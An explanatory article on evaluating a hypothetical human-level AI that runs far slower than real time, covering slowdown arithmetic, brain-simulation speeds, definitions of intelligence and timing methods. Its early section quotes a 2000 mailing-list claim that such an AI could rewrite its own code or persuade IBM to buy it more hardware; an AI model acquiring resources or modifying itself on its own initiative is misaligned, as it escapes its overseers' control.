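# Detecting human-level AI that runs far slower than real time, and what this means for capability evaluation

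## What it means for a human-level AI to run slower than real time

A human-level AI that runs slower than real time is a hypothetical system that can do the intellectual work of a competent adult, to the same standard, but takes perhaps a thousand or a million times as long. Such a system would be hard to test because evaluators usually have only a few weeks with a new AI system before someone must decide whether to release or restrict it. In that time a very slow system might finish almost nothing, and its score would look like that of a system that cannot do the work at all. Nobody has announced such a system, and most AI systems of 2026 answer faster than people do, so the evidence comes from calculation and from partial cases, such as simulations of brains on supercomputers.

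Mike Linksvayer (2000) asked whether an intelligent machine could run on slow hardware in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, posted in April 2000 to the Extropians mailing list, an early internet forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He was describing a Stanford debate about whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. Someone there had asked two of the speakers, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, whether an intelligent program developed over the next century could have run on the computers of 2000. Both seemed to think that those computers lacked the storage or the processing power. Linksvayer could accept the point about storage, but on processing power he asked, "why can't it just be really slow?"

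Billy Brown, another member of the list, answered that in theory it could, with enough storage, but that nobody would have any use for a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) disagreed, writing that the AI would do "a great deal of good". He argued that it could rewrite its own source code, however slowly, or talk IBM into buying it more hardware, and that it could run much faster on next year's machines. Its makers would also at least know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. Brown (2000) replied that he would have agreed if the AI were one or two orders of magnitude slower than a person, but at six orders of magnitude a ten-minute conversation would take almost 20 years, and finding out whether the AI was human-equivalent would take many decades. He put the limit of usefulness, even for a research tool, at two to three orders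 of magnitude.

Brown's arithmetic is correct: slowed down a million times, a ten-minute conversation would take ten million minutes, or 19 years. This assumes that the machine listens as slowly as it talks, which seems fair for a system that has to think about what it hears. If listening took no time and the machine spoke for half of the ten minutes, the conversation would still last nine and a half years. The "many decades" figure is also correct, since fifty years of running would give the machine about 26 minutes of thought.

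The same arithmetic weakens some of Yudkowsky's reasons. An hour of programming would take the AI 114 years, and a ten-minute pitch to IBM another 19. His point about next year's hardware still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the AI gets done during the slow run, but it helps only people who already believe that the program is intelligent and worth moving. Yudkowsky asked what a slow human-level AI would be good for, and Brown also asked how anyone would know that they had one, which is the problem evaluators face.

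### The slowdown factor and the evaluation window

Call a system human-level if it can do the cognitive tasks that a competent adult can do, to the same standard, with time left out of account. (Whether time should be left out is a separate dispute.) Its slowdown factor, *s*, is the time the system takes for a task divided by the time a competent person takes for the same task:

*s* = (system's time) / (person's time)

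At *s* = 1,000 the system is a thousand times slower than a person, and below 1 it is faster. Wall-clock time is time as it passes for the evaluator. Dividing it by *s* gives human-equivalent time, which is how long a person would need for the same amount of work. The evaluation window, *W*, is the wall-clock time available for testing before a decision is due. The longest task that the system can finish inside the window, measured in human time, is then

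*L* = *W* / *s*

An evaluator who wants to see the AI finish a task that takes a person *L* hours needs a window of at least *s* × *L* hours, where *s* is the slowdown factor. The table applies this to a three-week window with the machine running day and night (504 hours). Its figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Slowdown factor *s* | Longest task finished in three weeks (human time) | Wall-clock time for a ten-minute conversation | Wall-clock time for eight hours of human work |
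|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504 hours | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| 10 | 50 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3.3 days |
| 100 | 5 hours | 17 hours | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 7 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 3 minutes | 69 days | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 18 seconds | 1.9 years | 91 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 seconds | 19 years | 913 years |

Brown's limit of two to three orders of magnitude corresponds to the rows for 100 and 1,000. In three weeks, the AI does about an afternoon's work at a slowdown of 100 and about half an hour's at 1,000. In the next row, three weeks is too short for even his ten-minute conversation. At a million, three weeks is equivalent to the time a person needs to read a short sentence.

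Most AI systems of 2026 would need a row above the first one. Suppose a language model takes twenty seconds to draft a page that would take a competent writer half an hour. Its slowdown factor on that task is 1/90. In three weeks it would do about 45,000 hours of human-equivalent work, so the window would hardly limit the length of the tasks.

The formula assumes that *s* is one number, though a system could easily be fifty times slower than a person at arithmetic and five thousand times slower at planning a project. It also assumes that the whole window goes to a single task. An evaluator who runs twenty tasks one after another at *s* = 100 has about 15 minutes of human time for each, instead of 5 hours. The gap in calendar time, however, is smaller than *s* suggests, because the definition counts only a person's working time. Someone with a 40-hour week works 120 hours in three weeks while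 a machine can work all 504, so a system at *s* = 4 that never stops gets about as much done as an office worker over the same three weeks, and slowness of that size hardly matters to an evaluator.

The slowdown factor covers the time a system takes to do a task, excluding the time it took to acquire the ability, so a huge count of operations doesn't by itself mean a slowdown. At the Stanford debate, John Koza, who bred programs by repeated selection, said (as Linksvayer remembered it, with some doubt about the details) that it took 10^15 operations to get a program to learn some tiny piece of human intelligence, equivalent to perhaps one second of brain activity. On ordinary PCs this meant months. A month for a second would be a factor of about 2.6 million. But Linksvayer objected that once a program has learned the behaviour, anyone can copy it without repeating the search.

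### Brain simulation as a numerical example

A slow human-level system could arise in several ways. Someone might find the right program before there is hardware fast enough for it, which is the case Linksvayer had in mind. A system might search or deliberate for a very long time before each answer. Or researchers might copy a human brain into a computer neuron by neuron, and the simulation might run slower than the brain. Brain simulation is the easiest of these to quantify, because neuroscientists routinely publish how slowly their simulations run.

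Such a simulation stores the state of every neuron. At each small time step, it updates all the neurons and delivers their electrical pulses (spikes) across the connections (synapses) to other neurons. If a simulated brain thought as a living one does, one simulated second would contain one second's worth of thinking, and the number of wall-clock seconds needed to compute it would be the slowdown factor. Neuroscientists call this ratio of wall-clock time to simulated time the real-time factor.

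In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors of the K computer in Kobe. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, a slowdown of *s* = 2,400, according to *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute behind the machine. The network was about 1% the size of the brain's and its connections were random. The team wanted to test the software and the machine rather than to learn about brains.

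Later runs were larger and much faster. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, spread over 14,012 graphics processors. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30, because the machine had more spikes to deliver. So even one network on one machine has no single slowdown factor. Speed also depended on activity in an earlier simulation, a 1.6-billion-neuron model of cat visual cortex, which *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists as roughly 643 times slower than real time *per hertz* of average firing rate.

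The newest brain simulations differ so much in detail that their speeds show no clear trend. In November 2025 a group from several Japanese institutions and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They modelled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments, and the simulation needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed, even much smaller ones, not uncommonly run thousands of times slower than real time. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, used much simpler neurons to simulate 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex about 15 times slower than real time. *Mechanistic bridges from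 receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, cites a detailed model of one region of rat cortex that needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is roughly 860 times slower than real time.

| Simulation | Neurons | *s* | Activity simulated in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, K computer (2013) | 1.73 billion | 2,400 | 13 minutes |
| Human-size model, 14,012 graphics processors (2022) | 86 billion | 65 to 119 | 4 to 8 hours |
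| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | about 10 million | at most 32 | at least 16 hours |
| Macaque visual cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | about 15 | 34 hours |
| Rat somatosensory cortex (cited 2026) | one region | about 860 | 35 minutes |

The last column is again calculated as *W* / *s*. Two recent projects are missing from the table because they yield no slowdown factor. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They report computation times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, but not how much brain activity the runs covered. If it was one second, *s* was about 2,900, and if it was ten, about 290. In the other project, Golosio and colleagues ran at most 230 million neurons and extrapolated from there to the size of the human cerebral cortex. Futurism reported that the team had demonstrated a network matching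 the cortex on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, but the runs were on a different machine.

None of these simulations is close to a human-level mind. Neither the mouse cortex nor CerebroSim includes plasticity, the changes in synapses that let brains learn. Feng and colleagues left it out because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. A brain with fixed synapses could not learn a new task the way people do, so it would presumably fail the definition of human-level at any speed. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. They note that the runs approaching human-brain scale use simplified biophysics. Only the range of speeds, from about ten to a few thousand times slower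 than real time, carries over to the slow-AI case.

Neuroscientists who run brain-scale simulations face the same problem as evaluators. *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* (2022) reports that these simulations run an order of magnitude slower than real time, which hinders the study of learning that unfolds over hours and days. At a slowdown of *s* = 65, simulating one day takes more than two months.

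The simulations also support Linksvayer's distinction between storage and speed. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks at mammalian scale, ahead of raw processing power. CerebroSim's whole brain does not fit on fewer than 4,608 of LineShine's nodes (its constituent computers), so with fewer it cannot run even slowly. CerebroSim can replace some storage with computation by regenerating each synapse from a formula when a spike arrives. In a test on a small part of the brain, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. But this method only works if synapses never change, and a mind that learned would have to store what it had learned.

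### Waiting, throughput and cost

People call an AI system slow when each answer takes a long time to arrive, when it gives few answers in a day, or when each answer is expensive. These problems often occur together but have different remedies, and only the wait for an answer counts toward *s*.

LineShine shows how the wait for an answer can change while daily output stays nearly the same. Feng and colleagues found that going from 4,608 nodes to 18,432 kept 94% efficiency, so four times the hardware ran the whole-brain model about 3.8 times as fast. The same 18,432 nodes could therefore run one fast copy of the model or four copies that are each 3.8 times slower. If the model were a mind taking a test, four short questions would take about equally long either way. One long question would take nearly four times as long on a slow copy, and the other three copies could help little unless the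 question could be split into parts. By the same reasoning, a hundred copies at *s* = 1,000 could finish a hundred half-hour tasks in three weeks, but they could not finish a single two-hour task in that time.

Cost can vary even more than the wait. At the speed of the rat-cortex model, a ten-minute conversation would take six days on 120 processors, or about 17,000 processor-hours. At the speed of the K computer run, it would take almost 17 days on 82,944 processors, or about 33 million processor-hours. The processors differ, so the comparison is rough, but the second conversation would use almost two thousand times as many processor-hours while taking less than three times as long. A system that answered within a minute by occupying an entire data centre could have a slowdown factor below 1, but its evaluators might still be able to afford only a handful of questions, however much time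 they had for testing.

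## Deciding whether speed is part of the capability

Suppose an AI system takes eleven months to write a correct proof that a competent mathematician would find in a working day. Whether it has the mathematician's ability depends on whether speed is part of that ability, and people who define machine intelligence have never agreed on this. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 1997, meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Shane Legg independently came up with the same term in 2001 as the title for a book, and that book's description of AGI doesn't mention speed.

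### A definition without time

In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence that has no term for time. An agent (a person, an animal or a program) deals with an environment in turns. At each turn it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and answers with an action. Its intelligence is the total reward it can expect, added up over every environment that a computer could run, with more weight on the simple ones:

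Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit in K(μ) halves the environment's weight.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) illustrates the scoring with a robot that has three buttons. At every turn, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and the robot earns a reward if it presses the matching button. The first press is worth 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so a perfect player gets a total of 1. A robot that always presses the same button has an expected total of 1/3.

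Neither total depends on how long a press takes. Ten presses determine 99.9% of the score. If a person takes one second per press, a system with a slowdown factor of *s* = 1,000 takes just under three hours for all ten, and one with *s* = 1,000,000 takes almost four months. Both systems get the same score as the person if they press the right buttons.

The main argument for leaving time out is that speed depends on the machine. A program moved to a computer ten times faster gives the same answers as before, and it would be odd to call it more intelligent. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that Legg and Hutter's definition, which leaves time out, cannot serve as a test. It adds up scores from infinitely many environments, with infinitely many turns in each, and it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore cap the number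 of turns. They also limit how long an environment takes to respond, because the test could otherwise be too slow to finish. They want a test that works for both very slow and very fast systems and that the examiner can stop at any moment. They leave open whether time should count, and two of the four tests they define take it into account.

A definition of intelligence that leaves out time also lets exhaustive search pass for intelligence. Suppose a puzzle has a trillion possible answers, and a program tries a million per second until one fits, which takes at most 11.6 days. If a person solves the puzzle by reasoning in ten minutes, the program looks like a reasoner with a slowdown factor of about 1,700. An evaluator can expose it by checking how its time grows on harder puzzles. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the highest-scoring agent would even be one that no computer could run at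 any speed. That agent is AIXI, a mathematical construction of Hutter's, which is uncomputable and can only be approximated.

One compromise is to count computing steps instead of seconds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe discuss a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it runs. With logarithms to base 2, a thousandfold increase in steps adds about ten bits. They explain that the measure counts steps because the complexity of an object can't depend on the speed of the machine. They use such measures to grade test problems, but an evaluator could try applying the same method to the system under test. This would penalise a program that tries a trillion answers, but not slow hardware, which runs the same steps over a longer time. It would also penalise a simulated brain, which spends most of its steps on modelling cells. Nobody knows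 how to count the steps in a person's head, so the measure can't be used to compare a system with human level.

### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists make a similar distinction between speed tests and power tests. A speed test has items that nearly everyone could solve, such as copying symbols or crossing out every letter *e* on a page, and the score is how many a person finishes before time runs out. A power test has items that range from easy to very hard, and enough time that a few more minutes would hardly change anyone's score. Many real tests mix the two.

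Whether a test is a power test depends on who takes it. An hour may be plenty for a person, but a system at *s* = 1,000 would finish at most half of the same test in a three-week evaluation window, so a power test for people becomes a speed test for the system. An evaluator who keeps a human test's time limit has decided that speed counts, perhaps without noticing.

The physicist Stephen Hawking's slow communication was a poor guide to his ability. In his last years he wrote by twitching a cheek muscle to pick out letters and words on a screen, at perhaps one or two words a minute. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, so his slowdown factor in conversation was roughly 100, and he would have failed any timed oral examination.

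On longer work the same handicap matters much less. Suppose Hawking thought about a paper for 160 hours at an ordinary pace and then needed 56 hours to write its 5,000 words, which someone else would have dictated in half an hour. His slowdown factor for the whole paper would be about 1.3. An evaluator who knew him only from conversation would have overestimated his slowdown at physics by a factor of about 75.

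Hawking's case supports using power tests when the bottleneck is output. Its implications are less clear for a system whose thinking is slow. Human testing offers little guidance there. No healthy adult thinks a thousand times slower than another, so testers have never had to decide how to score such a person.

### Speed inside the score or next to it

Two recent frameworks for measuring progress toward AGI handle speed in different ways, although both start from research on human cognition.

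*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This definition doesn't mention speed, but speed is one of the ten abilities the paper scores, along with others such as mathematics, reasoning and working memory. The ten abilities follow a psychological theory based on a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each is worth 10%, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. The speed score covers how quickly a system does simple tasks: reading, writing, basic arithmetic, reacting to a stimulus, spotting a target in a text and moving a mouse pointer.

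A system that did everything else perfectly but far too slowly would therefore score at most 90%, so it could never count as AGI by this measure. Its maximum score is probably a little lower, because some items under the other headings also involve time. Graders look at how *rapidly* a system produces ideas or names objects, how fast it scans a complex picture, and whether it can hold a spoken conversation without long delays. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 57%, so the slow system might still beat it by about 30 points if graders waited long enough for its answers.

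A score of 90% would also be ambiguous, because a fast system that knew no mathematics but was perfect in the other nine abilities would get the same total. A decision-maker would want to treat the two systems very differently. The speed score doesn't correspond to the slowdown factor on serious work, since a system could earn the full 10% on these simple tasks and still be very slow at long ones.

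Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, and speed is not among them. They compare a system with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report what share of the sample it outperforms on each faculty. They treat response speed separately because, in their view, it is only partly cognitive: it depends on a system's thinking strategies and how well it connects the problem with what it knows, but also on its hardware and network connection. They still want evaluators to measure speed across all the faculties, since a correct answer can come too late. A self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Legg, who helped write a definition that leaves out time, is also a co-author of this framework.

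For a very slow system, this second approach seems better because it separates reasoning from speed, and better hardware could remove the delay without changing the reasoning. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, and they name instructions, answer format and tools, but not time limits. If evaluators also apply the same time limits to both, speed will still affect all ten scores.

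### The dispute over slow minds

Philosophers argued about slow machines in the 1980s, in the debate over whether running a program could be enough to have a mind. John Searle had argued in 1980 that it could not. In his thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a program by hand. People outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand the messages. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand them either.

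Several critics objected that intuitions about John Searle's Chinese room can't be trusted, because the man inside would probably need millions of years to answer a simple question. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared him to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, which are what light consists of, but the room stays dark because he would have to wave it about 450 trillion times a second to produce visible light. An onlooker would be wrong to conclude that light has nothing to do with electromagnetism. Stevan Harnad accepted that such replies can correct our intuitions, but he saw no argument for the further claim that computation becomes thought once it is fast enough. The magnet comparison doesn't settle whether speed matters, since slow waving really does fail to produce visible light. A very slow system may be a mind that people fail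 to recognise, or it may not be a mind at all.

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed matters without relying on such a threshold. He started from *Flatland*, a Victorian novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that a flat brain is impossible, because on a flat surface even five points cannot all be wired to each other without wires crossing. Dennett answered that signals can take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain can therefore have any connections, but waiting at crossings slows it down. A being that can't work out what is going on around it quickly enough to fend for itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is.

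In this argument, speed matters relative to the surroundings. Dennett wrote that in a universe where all the relevant events happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

Dennett then imagined two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. He thought we might for this reason call the fast machine "literally a mind" and deny that the slow one is. He made a similar point about the American plan in the 1980s to shoot down missiles from space. Control software that ran a thousand times too slowly would be useless, even if it was the right program.

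But Dennett did not think that slowness would refute a theory of intelligence. If researchers found the right program and no computer could run it fast enough, he wrote, engineers would be crushed, but scientists could still claim to have discovered the essence of mentality. Speed therefore matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a system can drive a car, but not to one who wants to know whether its makers have found the right program.

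Searle replied, in private correspondence that Dennett quotes, that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". On this view, a robot could imitate a person perfectly in real time and still have no mind. Dennett later complained in the *New York Review of Books* that Searle had never answered *Fast Thinking*. The two were partly talking about different things, since Searle cared about conscious understanding and Dennett about what a system can do. A capability evaluator can leave open whether a system is conscious, because a system that designs a working weapon is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

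Dennett's argument has two limits as a reason for counting speed. It applies only where the surroundings keep changing, and a theorem stays where it is for as long as the system needs. His verdict on the slow twin could also expire. He cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the time. If the estimate was right, a program that needed all of those operations would have run at *s* = 100,000 in 1987. Supercomputers passed 10^15 operations per second in 2008, so the same program could then have run at about human speed, and an evaluator who had dismissed it in 1987 would have been wrong within about twenty years. (Dennett himself warned that the estimate might be far too low.)

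### How pace affects observers

Speed may influence even an evaluator who has decided to ignore it. Dennett suggested in the 1990s that people most readily see a mind in things that move at a human pace. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies of this idea.

In one study, 240 people rated animals, plants and a rock on how fast they move and how much they seem to have a mind. The further something's speed was from human speed, whether faster or slower, the less mind people attributed to it. This correlation averaged −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of participants. Brain weight did not predict the ratings for the animals.

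People already have many beliefs about familiar animals, so Morewedge and colleagues next showed 63 students short films of robots, toy figures and moving shapes at different speeds. The slow versions ran 2 to 14 times slower than normal and the fast ones 2.5 to 8 times faster. Students saw the most consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence in the films at normal speed, and speed accounted for about 15% of the variation in their ratings. Another 49 students watched people walking down a street at roughly half the normal pace, at normal pace, or one and a half times as fast. They judged the people walking at normal pace the most intelligent and competent.

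The last study is the most interesting for slow AI because what people judged never changed. In a short cartoon, a purple blob moved down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The people in the background moved at the blob's pace for some of the 94 students, and about three times faster or slower for others. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when its pace matched that of the people around it. This fits Dennett's point about relative speed, but the effect was small (about 4% of the variation) and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

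Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) later cast doubt on this explanation in *Timescale Halo*. They found that the effect was mediated by how positively people rated the person overall. They suggest that observers like people of average speed better, and that the bias may have little to do with perceiving minds. Under either explanation, evaluators would mark down a slow system.

These experiments are indirect evidence at best. They concern speed of movement, while a slow AI would be slow to answer, and the largest slowdown in the films was a factor of about 14. Nobody has tested how people judge something that takes a week to have what would normally be a ten-minute conversation. The participants were also students giving first impressions, unlike most evaluators. Still, the experiments are a reason to have graders read finished answers without knowing how long each one took. They may also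 be a reason to be cautious about our impression that the beer-can machine is mindless, which perhaps comes partly from its slowness.

### Matching the definition to the decision

An evaluator should choose a definition based on what the verdict will be used for. The table shows three common decisions about a hypothetical system that reasons well at *s* = 1,000. The times are calculated.

| Decision | Does time count? | Verdict at *s* = 1,000 |
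|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the system today | Yes, against the deadline of the job | Useless for most work, since an eight-hour job takes 11 months |
| Whether it is dangerous today | Yes, against the time that the harmful task allows | Harmless where someone has to react quickly, possibly dangerous where nobody is in a hurry |
| Whether it would be dangerous after a speed-up | No | Human-level |

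The right measure of a system's usefulness today is the share of tasks it finishes correctly before their deadlines. Deadlines differ so much that a single time limit makes little sense. Six hours is too long to fix a bug that has taken down a hospital's computers, but it is fine for a report due the next morning.

Danger today is harder to judge, because some harmful tasks have no deadline. A system running at *s* = 1,000 can't cheat someone over the telephone, because it would have to answer within a second or two. But if it is looking for a flaw in widely used software that an expert would need 40 hours to find, it needs about four and a half years. That is dangerous if the flaw goes unnoticed for ten years, but not if the next update removes it. Before treating slowness as a safeguard, an evaluator should ask how long the opportunity lasts.

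When the worry is a later speed-up, time should stay out of the score, but then it matters whether the system reasons or searches exhaustively. Suppose both kinds of system become a thousand times faster. The reasoner at *s* = 1,000 can now do everything it could do before at human speed. The program that took 11.6 days to try a trillion answers now takes about 17 minutes, but if each extra digit in a puzzle multiplies the possible answers by ten, three more digits bring the time back to 11.6 days. This difference hardly matters for danger today, because a software flaw found by brute force does as much damage as one found by insight.

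An evaluator often doesn't know which of these decisions will come up, or has to serve all three. The safest course is then to follow Burnell and colleagues and record, for each kind of task, both how good the answers are without a time limit and how long they took. Anyone can later use these results to work out what the system would have finished by a given deadline, whereas a zero on a timed test doesn't show what it would have done with more time.

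## Measuring how slow the system is, and whether it is only slow

An evaluator who knows how long an answer took still has to find out why. A system may take three weeks on a task that takes a person half an hour because it thinks slowly, or because it spent most of that time waiting for a free processor. If it thinks slowly, it may be slower than a person by the same factor on every task, or by a larger factor on longer tasks.

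### Timing the system and the people

The evaluator should log when the system receives a task, when it starts and stops computing, when it calls a tool and gets a result back, and when it starts and finishes writing its answer. Several competent people then do the same task, and the evaluator keeps the same kind of log for them. The table gives an invented example of a programming task that takes a person half an hour.

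| Part of the run | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a free processor | 380 hours | none |
| Thinking | 40 hours | 20 minutes |
| Running tests on the code | 20 hours | 4 minutes |
| Writing out the answer | 60 hours | 6 minutes |
| Total | 500 hours | 30 minutes |

The totals give a slowdown factor of *s* = 1,000. Without the queue it is 240, and for thinking alone it is 120. The 500-hour total matters to someone who needs the program by Friday, but the 40 hours of thinking are the better guide to how slowly the system reasons. The evaluator has to exclude the same items from the system's time and the person's. Dividing the system's 40 hours of thinking by the person's whole half hour would give 80, which is too low.

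The row for tests is harder to classify. In this example a test run takes 4 minutes, and the person ran the tests once while the system ran them 300 times, for a total of 20 hours. The tool determines how long each run takes, but the number of runs is part of how the system works, so those 20 hours belong in *s*.

The evaluator then computes *s* for each task and averages only over tasks of the same kind. Averaging the logarithms of *s* is better, because one very slow task dominates an ordinary average. Factors of 10 and 1,000 have an ordinary average of 505, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100.

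### Taking out the time spent on output

Thinking can be hard to separate from writing because many systems, including language models, think by writing. Clinicians face a similar problem with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). In a common test of mental fluency, patients say as many words as they can that begin with a given letter, usually in one minute. Those with weak speech muscles say fewer words even if they think of just as many.

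The Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen (ECAS), a test of 15 to 20 minutes, corrects for this. According to *Sensitivity and Specificity of the ECAS in Parkinson's Disease*, it asks for words beginning with S and for four-letter words beginning with T, and uses a verbal fluency index that allows for slow movement. *Evidence of Social Understanding Impairment in Patients with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* gives the formula. After the test, the patient reads the same words aloud, and then

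index = (time to generate the words − time to read them aloud) / number of words

The index is roughly the thinking time per word, so a lower value is better. Here are three invented people:

| | Words in 60 seconds | Time to read them aloud | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 15 | 9 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Patient who speaks slowly | 10 | 26 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Patient who finds words slowly | 10 | 6 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

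The two patients said the same number of words, but only the second was slow to think of them. The correction doesn't remove every difference between real patients and healthy people. In *The Edinburgh Cognitive and Behavioural ALS Screen*, a Chinese study, patients averaged 15.28 out of 24 for fluency and healthy participants averaged 19.44, so slow speech probably wasn't the whole explanation.

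An evaluator could do the same with an AI by having the system copy out its own finished answer and subtracting the copying time. This removes the slowdown if only the output channel is slow. If the whole computer is slow, copying is slow too, and the slowdown remains after the subtraction. A system a thousand times slower than the healthy person in the table would take 60,000 seconds to generate its 15 words and 9,000 to read them, so its index would be 3,400 seconds, still a thousand times the person's.

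The method assumes that the system does not think while it produces output. A system that plans its next sentence while a slow interface prints the last one would seem to think faster than it does, because subtracting the output time also removes some of its thinking time.

### What response time can reveal

Psychologists often model how long people take over test questions with a formula that Wim van der Linden published in 2007. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the assumptions behind AI evaluations, ask whether it also works for AI systems. For each person and question, the model predicts the response time *T*:

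log *T* = τ − φ × ζ + noise

Here τ is how much time the question usually takes, ζ is the person's speed, and φ is how strongly a person's speed affects the time on that question. Psychologists often combine this with a model of whether answers are correct and let speed correlate with ability, so that response times help estimate a person's ability.

Jo and Wilson argue that response time is weak evidence of ability for most AI systems, because delays come mostly from the hardware, the network and batching (processing several requests together). They make an exception for systems that can choose how long to think. Their version of the formula for these systems uses ζ for how much computation a system tends to spend, and adds a term for factors such as hardware and server load. *T* can then be measured in seconds, arithmetic operations or reasoning tokens (the word fragments that a language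 model produces while thinking).

With this version, an evaluator could see whether a system uses more computation than a question needs, or whether its answers improve when it thinks for longer. But a long response time would still not be evidence of low ability, because response time depends on design and settings. The proposal is also untested, since the paper's experiments instead measure how much scores change when someone rewords a question.

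An evaluator of a very slow system should therefore log operations as well as seconds, because slow hardware adds only to the seconds.

Van der Linden's original formula can also help to compare a slow system with a person. If it holds for both of them, subtracting one equation from the other cancels τ, and what remains is the logarithm of the slowdown factor:

log *s* = φ × (person's speed − system's speed) + noise

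If φ is the same for every task, the slowdown *s* is too, apart from noise. If φ is larger for long tasks, *s* grows with task length. A single timing can't show which is true.

### The slowdown profile

The slowdown profile of a system is the way its slowdown factor changes from short, easy tasks to long, hard ones. A simple way to estimate it is to plot the system's times against human times, both on logarithmic scales, and fit a straight line:

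log *T*(system) = log *s* + *b* × log *T*(human)

This follows from the definition of *s* and the assumption of a straight line. It is not an established test, and nobody seems to have tried it on a slow AI. Times are in minutes, so *s* is the slowdown on a task that takes a person one minute. The slope *b* says how the system's time grows. If *b* is near 1, the system is about equally slow at everything. If *b* is well above 1, its method scales worse than a person's. Here are two imaginary systems that both have *s* = 1,000:

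| Human time | Uniformly slow system (*b* = 1) | Search-like system (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 1,000 minutes (17 hours) |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 minutes (7 days) | 100,000 minutes (69 days) |
| 100 minutes | 100,000 minutes (69 days) | 10,000,000 minutes (19 years) |

The first task doesn't distinguish the two systems. But after a thousandfold speed-up, the uniformly slow system would finish the 100-minute task in 100 minutes, while the search-like system would still need a week.

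In a three-week window (30,240 minutes), the uniformly slow system finishes the first two tasks in less than eight days. The search-like system finishes the first and then spends the remaining 29,240 minutes on the second without producing an answer. If it would eventually have finished, the second task takes at least 29 times as long as the first, so *b* is at least 1.46. But if it can't do the task at all, there is no finishing time, and this lower bound on *b* doesn't apply.

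An evaluator could instead choose shorter tasks, but the slope *b* would then be less certain. With human times of 1, 2 and 5 minutes, the uniformly slow system needs 8,000 minutes in total and the search-like one needs 30,000, which just fits into the window. If individual times typically differ from the line by a factor of two, the standard error of *b* (its typical error) is about 0.6 for these three tasks, compared with 0.2 for tasks of 1, 10 and 100 minutes. An error of 0.6 would make it hard to tell a slope of 2 from a slope of 1. Using four tasks of each length would halve the error but take four times as long, unless several copies of the system can run at once.

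Uneven skills alone can produce a steep slope. Suppose a system is always 50 times slower than a person at arithmetic and 5,000 times slower at planning. If the evaluator tests it on a one-minute sum and a 100-minute planning task, it takes 50 and 500,000 minutes, so *b* is 2 even though the slowdown within each skill is constant. The evaluator should therefore compare short and long tasks of the same kind, such as planning a day and planning a month.

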